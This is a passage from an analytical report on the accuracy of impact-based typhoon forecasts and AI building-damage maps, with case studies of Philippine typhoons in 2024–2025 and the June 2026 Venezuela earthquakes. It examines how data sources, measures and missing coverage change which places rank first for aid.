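The larger test so far is in *Towards a global impact-based forecasting model for tropical cyclones*, by Kooshki Forooshani and colleagues, including staff from 510 and OCHA. It covers 39 typhoons from 2006 to 2020 and introduces the finer-grid version of the model mentioned earlier. The team held out one typhoon at a time, converted the grid predictions back to municipalities, and scored how well the model identified those that lost more than 10% of their houses.

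| | Version of 510's model | New grid model |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 254 | 295 |
| Misses | 193 | 152 |
| False alarms | 173 | 169 |
| Recall | 57% | 66% |
| Precision | 60% | 64% |

The grid model found 41 more badly damaged municipalities with slightly fewer false alarms. How much of that improvement came from the grid is unclear, because the grid model also had extra predictors and a separate stage for severe damage. UNDRR describes the operational model as also having two stages, so the comparison may overstate the gain an agency would see.

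By a different measure, the grid model did slightly worse than a version of 510's model. On the 12 most recent typhoons, its errors were slightly larger in municipalities with more than 10% damage. Both models had large errors in the worst-hit places. Where more than half the houses were destroyed, the grid model was typically off by about 34 percentage points.

More importantly, the team used observed wind and rain, so the recall of 57% to 66% applies when the storm's path and strength are already known. An agency that acts three days ahead has to expect lower recall. Kammuri is an example of how bad the result can get, but one storm isn't enough to establish what is typical.

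### When the payout doesn't match the loss

Yes-or-no scores also don't measure the size of a mistake. Suppose a fund pays $6 million whenever its trigger fires. Three storms hit that would have justified early aid of $6 million, $1 million and $15 million, and the trigger fires for the first two. A yes-or-no score would count two hits and one miss, but the fund paid the right amount only for the first storm. It overpaid by $5 million for the second and fell short by $15 million for the third.

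Funders call the possibility of such mismatches basis risk. Thompson and Gibbins distinguish two kinds. In the first, the forecast is sound but the less likely outcome happens. Storms with a 75% chance of striking will miss a quarter of the time, and an agency can plan for that. In the second, the probabilities are wrong, so that storms given a 75% chance strike only half the time. An agency can fix this by correcting the model or raising the threshold.

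A single false alarm looks the same in both cases. Thompson and Gibbins object to the term "false alarm" because any system that acts on uncertain forecasts will sometimes act when no disaster follows. Their interviews and survey of people in the field suggest that organisations still find these cases hard to explain, and that both false alarms and misses reduce trust.

### Why a few activations prove little

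Suppose a trigger has fired three times and a damaging typhoon has followed each time. If half of the trigger's alarms were false, the chance of this perfect record would still be 0.5³, or 12.5%. More generally, if a share f of alarms is false and the alarms are independent, the chance of n hits in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for f gives the highest false alarm share still reasonably compatible with a perfect record. The last column assumes that the trigger fires once every 3.4 years.

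| Hits in a row | False alarm share could be as high as | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 10 |
| 5 | 45% | 17 |
| 10 | 26% | 34 |
| 29 | 10% | 99 |

Showing that fewer than one alarm in ten is false would take about a century of unbroken success, and no trigger stays the same for that long. The Red Cross approved its first typhoon protocol in 2019 and a revised one in 2024, and OCHA refined its regional thresholds after the 2024 season. Correct alarms under an old threshold are only weak evidence about a new one.

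Counting municipalities instead of storms overstates how much the track forecast has been tested. If the forecast track is 150 km off, the model gets every municipality along it wrong for the same reason. Results from 200 municipalities in one typhoon can show a good deal about which kinds of houses collapse in a given wind, but they test the track forecast only once.

Activation reports also don't show misses, because a missed storm doesn't produce one. To measure recall, analysts have to start from a list of all damaging typhoons and check what the model predicted for each one at the deadline.

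### The storms of 2024 and 2025

In late 2024, six cyclones struck the Philippines in five weeks and affected more than 13 million people. The forecast for the last of them, Man-yi, missed OCHA's 72-hour deadline. CERF moved about $7 million from anticipatory action to ordinary emergency response. Families began to receive UNICEF's share of the cash in December, weeks after the storms.

Some agencies acted before Man-yi. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) carried out part of its plan and moved 283 fishing boats to safety. According to the Philippine Daily Inquirer's *Study*, FAO also gave cash to 2,813 households and finished eight hours before the typhoon struck. CERF's report, however, describes FAO's early cash as "not fully activated" and partly replaced by paid work and livelihood grants afterwards. Other donors may have provided some of the cash, which would explain the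 difference. According to the IFRC, the Red Cross strengthened 124 houses before Man-yi and helped 17 households before an earlier storm, Yinxing.

A year later, two typhoons arrived within a week of each other. Kalmaegi did not meet the Red Cross trigger, but Fung-wong did.

| November 2025 | Kalmaegi | Fung-wong |
|---|---|---|
| Red Cross protocol activated | No | Yes |
| Houses recorded as destroyed | 42,780 | 25,764 |
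| Deaths recorded | 253 | 33 |

Kalmaegi destroyed more houses and killed far more people than Fung-wong, but only Fung-wong triggered aid. Anticipation Hub's *The Philippine Red Cross acts to protect people* explains that Kalmaegi's winds were too weak for the trigger and that rain, floods and landslides caused most of the damage. Fung-wong may have killed fewer people partly because more than 1.5 million evacuated before it. But evacuation doesn't save houses, and Kalmaegi was the worse storm by house destruction, which the model uses as its label.

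The Red Cross's activation for Typhoon Fung-wong was a hit if scored on wind speed but a false alarm if scored on destroyed houses. The Red Cross acted on 7 November, after PAGASA forecast winds of 195 km/h, and the typhoon made landfall at 185 km/h, exactly the wind threshold. The recorded number of destroyed houses was about half of 50,000, the lowest figure in the Red Cross's national damage trigger.

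The date of the count also matters. On 11 November, ReliefWeb listed 20,500 houses destroyed by Kalmaegi. By 20 November, that figure had more than doubled to 42,780. An analyst who compared Kalmaegi's earlier figure with Fung-wong's later total would have concluded that the Red Cross had acted on the more destructive storm.

It isn't clear how much 510's model contributed to the UN's decision. WFP's *Anticipatory Action to mitigate the impacts of Super Typhoon Uwan* (Uwan is Fung-wong's local name) attributes the activation on 6 November to the model's damage forecast. The UN instead cites a forecast of winds above 185 km/h, three days before the expected landfall, and reports that CERF released nearly $6 million within two minutes of confirmation. If the wind forecast alone was enough, the payout is evidence of fast administration but provides little evidence about the model. WFP also gives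 no predicted number of houses to compare with the 25,764 recorded.

Fung-wong came ashore in Aurora province, outside the three regions that OCHA's framework covers. WFP could pay families there and in two neighbouring provinces only because it had $3.1 million from Germany. It sent $73 to each family and reached 210,000 people. The Red Cross used 20,725 Swiss francs to strengthen 224 houses for 1,120 people, under a protocol designed to help 15,000.

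Even these basic figures vary between accounts. WFP lists three provinces for its payments, while Anticipation Hub lists five. An IFRC evaluation in 2025 found no systematic tracking of reach or effectiveness. To judge whether it chose the right places, an agency would need to know how many of the people it paid lived in municipalities that then lost a large share of their houses, and how many such municipalities it left out.

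## How accurate AI damage maps are

After a storm or earthquake, satellites and drones can photograph the damage within days, often before inspectors can arrive, and AI can turn the photographs into a map that grades the damage to every building. This map is usually more accurate than a forecast, but it is still an estimate, and its errors depend on the camera, the disaster and the neighbourhood.

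Copernicus and other expert services still do most of their damage mapping by eye. *Efficient Fine-Tuning For Building Damage Assessment with High-Resolution Optical Satellite Imagery* (Gapp, Henry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that one person can grade at most 100 buildings an hour. The 2023 earthquakes in Turkey and Syria damaged or destroyed about 160,000 buildings, so grading those alone would take one person at least 1,600 hours.

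### From photographs to a map

Software usually starts by outlining every building in an image from before the disaster, when the roofs were whole, or by taking the outlines from an existing map. It then lines this image up with one from after the disaster and compares the two. A model gives each building a damage grade, and analysts add up the grades for each village or district and use the totals in the ranking.

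Mistakes in the building outlines affect every later step. If the outlines are a few metres off, the model may grade the street instead of the house. If they were drawn before a settlement was built, none of its houses can count as damaged.

Microsoft's tool HASTE needs only an image taken after the disaster and existing building outlines. An analyst labels some damaged and intact buildings, and a small model learns from these examples and classifies every pixel in the scene (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, *HASTE*, 2026). Each building's score is the share of its usable pixels that the model classifies as damaged. For example, a building with 200 usable pixels, 90 of them classified as damaged, scores 45%. Someone still has to choose the score at which a building counts as damaged.

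### What each kind of image can show

| Image | Size of a pixel | Main strength | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical satellite | 30 to 80 cm | Covers a whole city at once | Cloud and darkness block it |
| Radar satellite | Under 1 m to 10 m | Works through cloud and at night | Harder to match with an ordinary photograph |
| Drone | 2 to 5 cm | Shows small holes and missing tiles | Covers a neighbourhood, not a county |

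Clouds can hide most of a disaster area. After Hurricane Melissa, they covered 65,000 of the 110,000 building outlines in Microsoft's satellite images of Black River, Jamaica, and 17,000 of 61,000 in Montego Bay. HASTE marks such buildings as unknown.

Radar sends out a signal and records the echo. Its images are often coarser than optical images, but they aren't always less accurate. *Earthquake damage mapped more comprehensively and accurately by radar satellites* reports that radar maps of damage from the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey outperformed comparable optical maps, whether the optical maps were made by software or by eye.

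Some damage is hard to see from above. An apartment block with a collapsed ground floor or a house with cracked walls and ruined rooms can still have an intact roof. Radar may detect that a block has dropped or tilted, because the radar echo changes, but it won't show ruined rooms. A drone could photograph the walls from the side, but mapping flights usually point the camera straight down.

Timing also affects the accuracy of flood maps, because water can drain within days and a house that was soaked to the ceiling may then look untouched. Two districts with the same flood damage can get different totals just because a satellite passed over one on Tuesday and the other on Friday.

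### xBD and its four grades

Many damage models are trained on xBD, a public set of satellite images covering about 425,000 buildings in 19 disasters. The often-quoted figure of 850,736 counts each building twice, once before the disaster and once after. Most of the disasters were in the United States and none was in Africa, according to the list in Gholami, Robinson and colleagues (2022), *On the Deployment of Post-Disaster Building Damage Assessment Tools using Satellite Imagery*.

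Annotators gave each building one of four grades, or left it unclassified.

| Grade | What annotators look for |
|---|---|
| No damage | No sign of water, burns, or harm to the structure or roof |
| Minor damage | Light burns, some water around the building, missing tiles or a cracked roof |
| Major damage | Part of a wall or roof gone, serious burns, or water or mud all around |
| Destroyed | Collapsed, burnt out, under water or no longer there |

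*Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) found 11 sets of aerial or satellite images for training damage models. In all 11, annotators labeled the damage from images without visiting the buildings, so the labels aren't ground truth.

Checking one kind of image against another can make a correct result look like an error. *Integrating post-event very high resolution SAR imagery and machine learning* tests a radar method in the Turkish city of Kahramanmaraş against damage that Copernicus identified in optical images. If radar detected a collapse that the optical images missed, the test would count it as a false alarm.

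After Hurricane Laura, agencies in Lake Charles, Louisiana, relied on people's readings of drone images instead of inspections. Manzini and colleagues cite a 2024 National Academies study, which found that wrong damage labels led to the demolition of houses that owners could have repaired.

### Drone and satellite labels for the same buildings

Manzini and colleagues compared damage labels based on drone images with labels based on satellite images for 15,814 buildings after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. About 90% of the buildings were from Ian. The drone labels already existed, and 83 annotators labelled the satellite images on the same scale. Reviewers who never saw the matching drone images then corrected about a quarter of the satellite labels. The satellite images were taken between five days before and two days after the drone flights. The team dropped one site because the floodwater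 had changed between the satellite and drone images.

The drone and satellite labels disagreed for 29.02% of the buildings, the lowest of four estimates. The estimates vary because most buildings appeared in more than one satellite image. The 29.02% comes from choosing an image that agreed with the drone label whenever there was one. Choosing the image taken closest in time to the drone flight gives 32%, and choosing one that disagreed whenever possible gives 36%.

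On average, the satellite labels showed less damage. The number of destroyed buildings was about the same, but the drone labels had more than twice as many buildings with major damage. (The paper puts the satellite shortfall at 120% to 133%, which is possible only as a share of the satellite count.)

Labels for two satellite images of the same building differed only 7.4% of the time, which Manzini and colleagues take as evidence that ordinary labelling noise can't explain the 29% gap between drone and satellite labels. But reviewers saw all the satellite images of a building side by side and could make their labels consistent, which weakens that evidence. Different people labelled the drone images, so some of the gap may come from differences between labellers rather than between images.

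The study had no ground inspections, so it can't show which labels were right. Drone images are much sharper, which is a good reason to trust them more for roof damage, but both kinds of image can miss water damage indoors.

The disagreement matters most for a ranking when the kind of image differs between districts. Suppose satellite labels find all the destroyed buildings but only about 45% of those with major damage, roughly as in the three hurricanes. The table shows three invented districts, each with 1,000 buildings.

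| District | Major damage | Destroyed | Total in drone images | Total in satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 200 | 100 | 300 | 191 |
| West | 300 | 100 | 400 | 236 |
| South | 0 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

If East has drone images and West has only satellite images, East's total is 300 and West's is 236, so East ranks first even though West has 100 more badly damaged buildings. With satellite images for both, West ranks first, 236 to 191. The agency should therefore compare districts using the same kind of image, even if that means ignoring sharper images of one district. It can still use the drone images to choose streets within East.

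Using the same kind of image everywhere can still give the wrong order. With satellite images alone, South moves from last place to first because satellites show its kind of damage well. An agency may have good reason to put destroyed houses first, but it should do that by choosing weights for the damage grades, not by failing to count other damage.

### Disasters and places the model hasn't seen

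Models are usually tested on disasters that also appear in their training data, but agencies need maps of new disasters. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition that measured the difference. Teams received an optical image from before each disaster and a radar image from after it, and had to outline every building and grade it as intact, damaged or destroyed. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher for correct grades, accurate outlines and few false detections.

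The best team scored 0.513 on unseen images from disasters in the training data. The final round used two 2025 disasters that were not in the training data, a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica. In that round, the same team scored 0.069 and the winner scored 0.182. The correlation between the two rankings of teams was only 0.35, so an agency that chose by score on familiar disasters could easily have picked a model that did poorly on new ones.

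A model loses points for badly drawn outlines as well as wrong grades, so a score of 0.182 doesn't mean that 18% of the grades were right. The drop in score is more informative than the score, but the test covered only two disasters, and the satellites and seasons also changed.

The task is difficult partly because each disaster has its own mix of damage. The wildfire destroyed 4,729 of 7,321 buildings, while the hurricane left most buildings damaged but standing. The winning team adjusted its cut-offs to the type of disaster, retrained on its most confident predictions for the new images, and combined several models. These steps raised its score from 0.110 to 0.182. Retraining a model on its own predictions can reinforce the model's mistakes, and the competition didn't measure how often that happened.

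Gapp and colleagues found a similar drop with optical images. Their model's F1 for grading damage was about 0.76 on xBD but between 0.17 and 0.42 in six Ukrainian cities, where the damage came from war. The model was better at finding buildings in those cities, with an F1 of 0.59 to 0.79.

Labelling a few local buildings recovered part of the loss. In a separate test that held back half of each city, 12 labelled buildings per grade, about half an hour's work, raised F1 for damage grades from 0.13 to 0.49 in Mariupol and from 0.42 to 0.49 in Rubizhne. Labels from other cities were less dependable. Training on the other five cities raised overall F1 in Rubizhne from 0.31 to 0.52 but lowered F1 for destroyed buildings from 0.76 to 0.43, so the original model would have been better for an agency looking for the worst-hit streets.

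Damage models can be especially inaccurate in poorer countries when their training data come mostly from richer ones. In 2022, Gholami and colleagues, including staff of the Netherlands Red Cross's 510 initiative, left one xBD disaster at a time out of training and tested the model on it. The F1 score for damage grades was 0.56 on a tornado in Joplin, Missouri, and 0.06 on floods in Nepal, compared with 0.60 on a random test set.

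Newer methods do better. *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery* (2026) tests a system called SIREN on disasters it wasn't trained on, and compares its counts of destroyed buildings with independent damage records. SIREN's average error per pair of images was 3.2 buildings for Hurricane Ian, compared with 5.7 for the next-best method. Its error was 8.0 compared with 12.6 for the 2025 Eaton fire in Los Angeles, and 1.7 compared with 1.8 for the nearby Palisades fire. All three disasters were in the United States, so the results don't show how accurate SIREN would be in Nepal. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, October 2026) still describes unseen disasters and regions as an open problem for the field.

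### Free images with 10-metre pixels

Sharp images may be late, expensive or missing. Europe's Sentinel satellites photograph most places at least once a week and the images are free, but one pixel covers 100 square metres, about the size of a house. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (Dietrich, Alfredsson and colleagues, 2026) matched Sentinel optical and radar images to 16 of the xBD disasters and trained models to tell damaged buildings from intact ones, but not to grade how severe the damage was.

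| Disaster left out of training | F1 for damage |
|---|---|
| Santa Rosa wildfire | 0.83 |
| Guatemala volcano | 0.83 |
| Nepal floods | 0.69 |
| Hurricane Matthew | 0.39 |
| Sunda Strait tsunami | 0.25 |

Sentinel images work well for mapping damage when fire, lava or water changes a large continuous area, but they fail when single buildings collapse in a dense city. The score for the Mexico City earthquake was zero, even though the training data included other images of the same earthquake. An agency could reasonably use Sentinel images to decide where to send drones first after a wildfire or a large flood, but a Sentinel map that shows no damage after an earthquake is no reason to skip a neighbourhood.

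### CLARKE and its tests

Texas A&M University's CLARKE grades damage to buildings and roads in drone images. It learned from images of more than 21,000 houses in ten disasters, and 125 responders from 63 agencies have trained to use it, according to Texas A&M (2026). The university says an assessment takes minutes instead of 18 to 24 hours.

Florida responders used an earlier version after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. It graded 415 buildings in 18 minutes of computing, according to *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025). The images' pixel size varied from 1.65 to 25.3 cm, which made the results worse. *Challenges and Research Directions* (2025) explains that the agencies had planned the flights for their own purposes, so the model's input was whatever images those flights produced.

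A larger test took place during an exercise in Florida and Missouri in May 2026. In *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*, Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report that CLARKE scored an F1 of 0.834 on 320 buildings. The type of F1 they used equals the share of buildings graded correctly. But only 31 buildings showed any damage, so a program that answered "no damage" every time could have scored about 0.90. The researchers also made the reference labels themselves from the images. They acknowledge that the exercise was a weak test of damage grading, yet they call the building tool mature. The result shows that CLARKE can run quickly within a real operation, but gives little evidence that it can tell a badly hit street from a lightly hit one.

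CLARKE marked 35% of the road length as damaged when the true figure was about 5%. The errors often arose because the road map didn't line up with the image, or because of shadows and dark tar. Manzini and colleagues conclude that CLARKE's road grading isn't ready for use. An agency that relied on it could wrongly decide that lorries couldn't reach a village.

### Field checks of Microsoft's maps

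HASTE and its predecessors have supported 31 disaster responses since 2023, including the mapping of the Venezuelan coast after the June 2026 earthquakes. Microsoft trains a new model for each disaster, which avoids much of the accuracy loss that comes from using an old model in a new place.

The best published field result comes from a tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in March 2023. *Rapid building damage assessment workflow* (Robinson, Fobi Nsutezo and colleagues, 2023) describes mapping the damage with the American Red Cross in under two hours per satellite scene. Checked against field data, the map had a precision of 86% and a recall of 80%. That is good enough to guide a first response, but the result covers only one small town and one type of disaster.

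An outside team found weaker results in Turkey. Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder (2025), in *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage*, compared Microsoft's map of the 2023 earthquakes with one from Google and the World Food Programme. Of 38 hospitals and dialysis centres, seven were damaged. Each map found three of the seven, a recall of 43%. With only seven damaged buildings, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 82%.

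Even in this check, the researchers had ground reports only for the 13 dialysis centres and judged the hospitals from satellite images. Of the four dialysis centres that were damaged, Microsoft's map marked none as damaged and Google's marked one.

Both maps sometimes missed buildings that had collapsed completely. One reason Microsoft's map missed them is that rubble can fall outside a building's old outline, where the software doesn't count it. The researchers also tried identifying damaged facilities by the share of damaged buildings in the surrounding 0.125-square-kilometre cell. This method found five of the seven damaged facilities with Microsoft's map and four with Google's, but it also raised more false alarms.

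Microsoft published accuracy figures for Jamaica too, but its analysts checked those maps by looking at the images again. The figures therefore measure how well the maps agree with an expert's reading of the images and can't account for damage that the images don't show.

### A correct total with the wrong order

Adding up the damaged buildings on a map can make it look more accurate than it is, because missed buildings and false alarms cancel out. Suppose an old town and a suburb have 1,000 buildings each. The map finds 60% of the damaged buildings in the old town and wrongly flags 5% of the intact ones. In the suburb it finds 92% but wrongly flags 20%.

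| | Truly damaged | Found | False alarms | Total on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old town | 400 | 240 | 30 | 270 |
| Suburb | 250 | 230 | 150 | 380 |
| Both | 650 | 470 | 180 | 650 |

The map's combined total for the two neighbourhoods is exactly right, but it ranks the suburb first even though the old town has 150 more damaged buildings. A government could use this map to decide how much money to request, but an agency choosing between the two neighbourhoods would wrongly send its aid to the suburb.

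Like gaps in a damage register, errors on a damage map cause problems when their rate differs between places, and that rate varies with the buildings. In the densest parts of the Turkish cities, the building outlines used for Microsoft's map often merged several small buildings into one, so the map could miss a single collapsed house in a mostly intact block. Agreement between the Microsoft and Google maps was 0.36 in Antakya but only 0.05 in Iskenderun, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

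False alarms can also push large towns too high in a ranking based on the number of damaged buildings. If a map wrongly flags 6% of intact buildings, an undamaged town of 10,000 buildings gets 600 false alarms and ranks ahead of a village that lost all 400 of its houses. Ranking by the share of buildings damaged would avoid this mistake, but the share has its own problems as a ranking goal.

Microsoft's figures for Jamaica show large differences within one hurricane. The number of damaged buildings is roughly the number flagged, times precision, divided by recall.

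| Area | Precision | Recall | Damaged buildings per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black River (satellite) | 82% | 96% | 854 |
| Montego Bay (satellite) | 71% | 86% | 826 |
| St Elizabeth (aircraft) | 91% | 76% | 1,197 |

If the maps flagged 1,000 buildings in Black River and 800 in St Elizabeth, Black River would rank first. After correction, St Elizabeth would rank first, with about 958 damaged buildings to Black River's 854. The agency can make this correction only if someone has checked a sample of buildings in each area. A check in Black River alone would give the wrong correction factor for St Elizabeth.

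## The Venezuela earthquakes of June 2026

On the evening of 24 June 2026, earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck northern Venezuela 39 seconds apart. Both began in Yaracuy state, but much of the shaking from the second spread east. The worst destruction was along the coast of La Guaira, a state of about 300,000 people just north of Caracas. Agencies had AI damage maps and modelled estimates within two days, and field figures followed over the next five months. The table lists the main ones by date.

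| Date (2026) | Buildings and debris | Cost | Deaths reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June (image date) | 58,870 buildings likely damaged or destroyed (radar) | | |
| 26 June | | $6.7 billion of damage (UNDP) | |
| 29 June | 855 buildings damaged, 189 of them collapsed (government); 1.2 million tonnes of debris (UNDP) | | About 1,700 |
| 3 July | | | 2,595 |
| 6 July | | $37 billion of damage (UNDRR) | |
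| 13 July | | $19.6 billion of damage (World Bank, published 23 July) | 4,561 |
| Mid-July | 2.1 million tonnes of debris (UNDP) | | |
| 21 July | 1,885 buildings at high risk and 1,785 with restricted use, in La Guaira alone (inspectors) | | |
| 24 July | 856 buildings affected (government) | | Over 5,500 |
| 3 August | | | 6,125 |
| 26 August | 190 buildings collapsed, nearly 10,700 homes at high risk (government) | | Over 6,400 |
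| 15 September | | Up to $21 billion of recovery needs (needs assessment) | |
| 3 December | | $21.9 billion of recovery needs (needs assessment) | |

### Which figures can be compared

The death toll is the easiest figure to follow because it is cumulative. The crisis analysts at ACAPS put it at 2,595 on 3 July, with another 40,000 people reported missing, in *Pre-existing vulnerabilities, access constraints, and anticipated impact in earthquake-affected areas* (2026). By late August it had passed 6,400, according to *Venezuela* (2026), a review by the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO). The early July figure was about 40% of the later one. Rescue teams were short of heavy machinery, so a ranking by confirmed deaths in early July would partly have reflected which places the machinery had reached.

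A figure may stop changing before it is final. IFRC's *Operation Update 2* (2026) gives the number of injured as 16,740 on both 17 July and 3 August, although the death toll rose by almost 1,200 in between. The authorities may have stopped updating the injury count.

The debris estimates also measure the same thing at two dates. UNDP's tool RAPIDA produced the first, with a warning that field inspections had to confirm it. UNDP's *The power of data* (2026) reports that sharper images and field checks then raised the estimate by 75%. This is the clearest case in the disaster of later evidence correcting an AI-assisted estimate, but it doesn't show whether the ranking of neighbourhoods was also wrong.

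The building counts are much harder to reconcile. Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek derived the figure of 58,870 from Sentinel-1 radar images taken the day after the earthquakes. According to Free Press Journal, they described it as a preliminary indicator of "abrupt surface change consistent with damage" that nobody had verified on the ground. Days later, the president of the National Assembly reported 855 damaged buildings. The radar figure is 69 times as large, but the two don't estimate the same quantity. The first includes any building where the surface changed enough to suggest damage, while the government hasn't made clear what damage qualified a building for its count.

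The official count can't include every damaged building, whatever the rule was. A month after the earthquakes, it had risen by just one, to 856, according to *Terremotos en Venezuela* (2026), a report from ACNUR, the UN refugee agency. Three days earlier, the head of the government's inspection commission had announced results for 6,907 buildings in the state of La Guaira. Inspectors had tagged 3,237 green for no risk, 1,785 yellow for restricted use and 1,885 red for high risk. The yellow and red tags total 3,670, more than four times the national count.

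UN documents repeat the figure of 856, which can make it look confirmed. Espacio Público (2026), a Venezuelan civil society group, compared the official figures with OCHA's and found identical building counts, including the 190 collapses. An analyst who treated the two as independent sources would be counting one source twice. The total of about 2,500 damaged structures that also circulated includes other infrastructure as well as buildings, so it isn't a competing estimate.

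The August figure of "nearly 10,700 homes" uses yet another unit. One apartment block can contain dozens of homes, and a block can be too dangerous to live in without having collapsed. The difference between 190 collapsed buildings and 10,700 high-risk homes is therefore not evidence that the damage spread or that the first count was wrong by a factor of 56.

### Three damage bills and a needs assessment

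UNDP, UNDRR and the World Bank all estimated direct physical damage, so their figures can be compared, and the highest is more than five times the lowest. UNDP (2026) published its $6.7 billion estimate two days after the earthquakes. UNDRR's estimate of $37 billion was made up of $24 billion for buildings and $13 billion for infrastructure, according to Global Issues' *Venezuela quake* (2026). The World Bank's *Global Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Estimation (GRADE) Report* (2026) attributes such gaps to differences in which assets each model includes, how it converts shaking into damage, and how far its makers check it against reports from the ground.

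For buildings, the gap between the two larger estimates seems to come mainly from the damage rate. UNDRR's *Analytical estimate of damages caused by the June 24, 2026 earthquakes* puts building damage at about 3% of the exposed stock, which implies a stock worth roughly $800 billion. The World Bank valued Venezuela's buildings and their contents at $932 billion and estimated $14.3 billion of damage to them, or 1.5%. The two stock values are roughly similar, assuming both cover the whole country.

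The World Bank's estimate deserves more weight than UNDRR's because its team adjusted the model to damage reports and engineering surveys available by 13 July. UNDRR offered its figure only as an order of magnitude. The World Bank reports that its rapid estimates are on average about 90% accurate compared with slower assessments, but that figure doesn't measure whether they assign damage to the right towns.

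The government and the UN launched the post-disaster needs assessment on 30 July and gave it 60 days (El Sol de Margarita, *Venezuela y ONU activan Evaluación de Necesidades Post-Desastre tras sismos*, 2026). On 15 September, they presented a first estimate of up to $21 billion (ABC Color, *Venezuela necesita hasta 21.000 millones de dólares para la recuperación*, 2026). In December, 162 days after the earthquakes, the estimate was $21.945 billion for seven states with about 12.56 million people (Morales, *Venezuela estima en USD 21.945 millones las necesidades de recuperación*, 2026).

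The needs assessment's $21.9 billion is an estimate of what recovery will cost, while the World Bank's $19.6 billion is an estimate of the cost of restoring what existed before. The World Bank notes that reconstruction, with debris clearance and stronger buildings, can cost two to two and a half times as much as replacement. At that ratio, $21.9 billion in needs would imply damage of about $9 billion to $11 billion, roughly half the World Bank's estimate. The ratio may not hold here, and the needs assessment may leave out some costs, so the closeness of the two figures is not good evidence for either.

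### Second place depends on the source

For an agency choosing where to send aid, the order of places matters more than any of these totals. ACAPS compared damage estimates from radar, AI analysis of optical images and Copernicus's detailed maps. La Guaira ranked first in every source, but second place was either Carabobo or Distrito Capital, which contains much of Caracas, depending on the source. The sources used different methods, covered different areas and defined damage differently, and ACAPS advised readers to treat the figures as a range.

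The World Bank's estimate shows that the order can also change within one source.

| State | Damage | Share of the value of buildings and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| La Guaira | $5.0 billion | 17% |
| Distrito Capital | $4.3 billion | 2% |
| Carabobo | $3.7 billion | 3.8% |
| Yaracuy | Under $3 billion | 4.6% |

La Guaira is first on both measures, so an agency with money for one state would choose it either way. An agency with money for two would add Distrito Capital if it ranked by total damage, but not if it ranked by share, because Yaracuy and Carabobo are both higher on that measure. Distrito Capital's total is high partly because it has so much expensive property. In Yaracuy, about 117,000 people experienced the most violent shaking recorded in the disaster.

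ACAPS warned that most reporting focused on La Guaira and Caracas, and that serious effects in Carabobo, Falcón, Miranda and Yaracuy might be going unreported because little information was coming out. Missing information could also affect ACAPS's own study, which chose states to analyse partly by how much information was available. It profiled La Guaira, Caracas, Carabobo and Yaracuy but not Miranda, where the World Bank later estimated $3.8 billion of damage, the third-highest total. ACAPS used several other criteria, so lack of information may not be the reason it left Miranda out.

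The building-level maps had similar gaps. Microsoft's covered the La Guaira coast. The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT), a charity that organises volunteer mappers, works with a broader public dataset, *2026 Venezuela earthquake*. By 2 July it covered Caracas, four areas on the La Guaira coast and the town of Morón in Carabobo, but nowhere in Yaracuy or Falcón. Ranking places by the number of damaged buildings on these maps would have given both states a zero because nobody had mapped them.

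Weighting the ranking towards poorer people would also have been difficult. Venezuela's last census was in 2011, and the 2025 household survey that the World Bank used was not designed to represent La Guaira, Carabobo or Aragua. An agency would have had only a rough idea of who was poor before the earthquakes, even in the worst-hit state.

### Thousands of damaged buildings in Caracas, or none

The dataset combines three AI products: HOT's fAIr tool, Microsoft's map, and the radar product from Scher and Van Den Hoek. fAIr supplies most of the results. Its damage model was trained on the mostly American xBD images and grades damage as minor, major or destroyed. These are its counts as of 2 July.

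| Area | Buildings | Flagged at any grade | Share flagged | Destroyed | Share destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caracas | 157,252 | 13,827 | 8.8% | 246 | 0.2% |
| La Guaira (town) | 18,430 | 3,244 | 17.6% | 140 | 0.8% |
| Catia La Mar | 24,495 | 3,063 | 12.5% | 285 | 1.2% |
| Caraballeda | 5,366 | 434 | 8.1% | 59 | 1.1% |
| Naiguatá | 2,438 | 519 | 21.3% | 16 | 0.7% |
| Morón | 12,369 | 982 | 7.9% | 75 | 0.6% |

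Caracas has by far the most flagged buildings, Naiguatá has the highest share flagged, and Catia La Mar has both the most buildings destroyed and the highest share destroyed. Caraballeda ranks fifth of the six places by share flagged but second by share destroyed. These rankings all come from the same model and from images taken in roughly the same week, so which place an agency would help first depends only on the measure it uses.

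In Caracas, fAIr flagged almost 14,000 buildings, while the radar product detected none. Neither is a believable count of damaged buildings. About 87% of fAIr's flags there were for minor damage, the hardest grade to see from a satellite. Caracas also has so many buildings that wrongly flagging 5% of the intact ones would produce more than 7,000 false alarms. The radar result conflicts with UNICEF figures cited by the World Bank, which put the number of damaged schools in Distrito Capital at 432, about a third of the total.

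The dataset's makers say both products struggled because most of the damage in Caracas was inside buildings or in weak ground floors, where it could not be seen from above. They therefore call their Caracas layer "a screening aid for human review". That label is sensible, but human review can't correct every error. Reviewers can dismiss a building that fAIr flagged wrongly, but they may never be shown a cracked apartment block with an intact roof.

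Combining the products doesn't solve this. The dataset gives a neighbourhood a higher certainty when more sources agree, which works reasonably well on the coast, where three products overlap. Caracas had only fAIr and the radar product. Since the radar product found no damage there, no building in the city could have been confirmed by two sources, however badly it was damaged. An agency that funded only places confirmed by two sources would have excluded Caracas.

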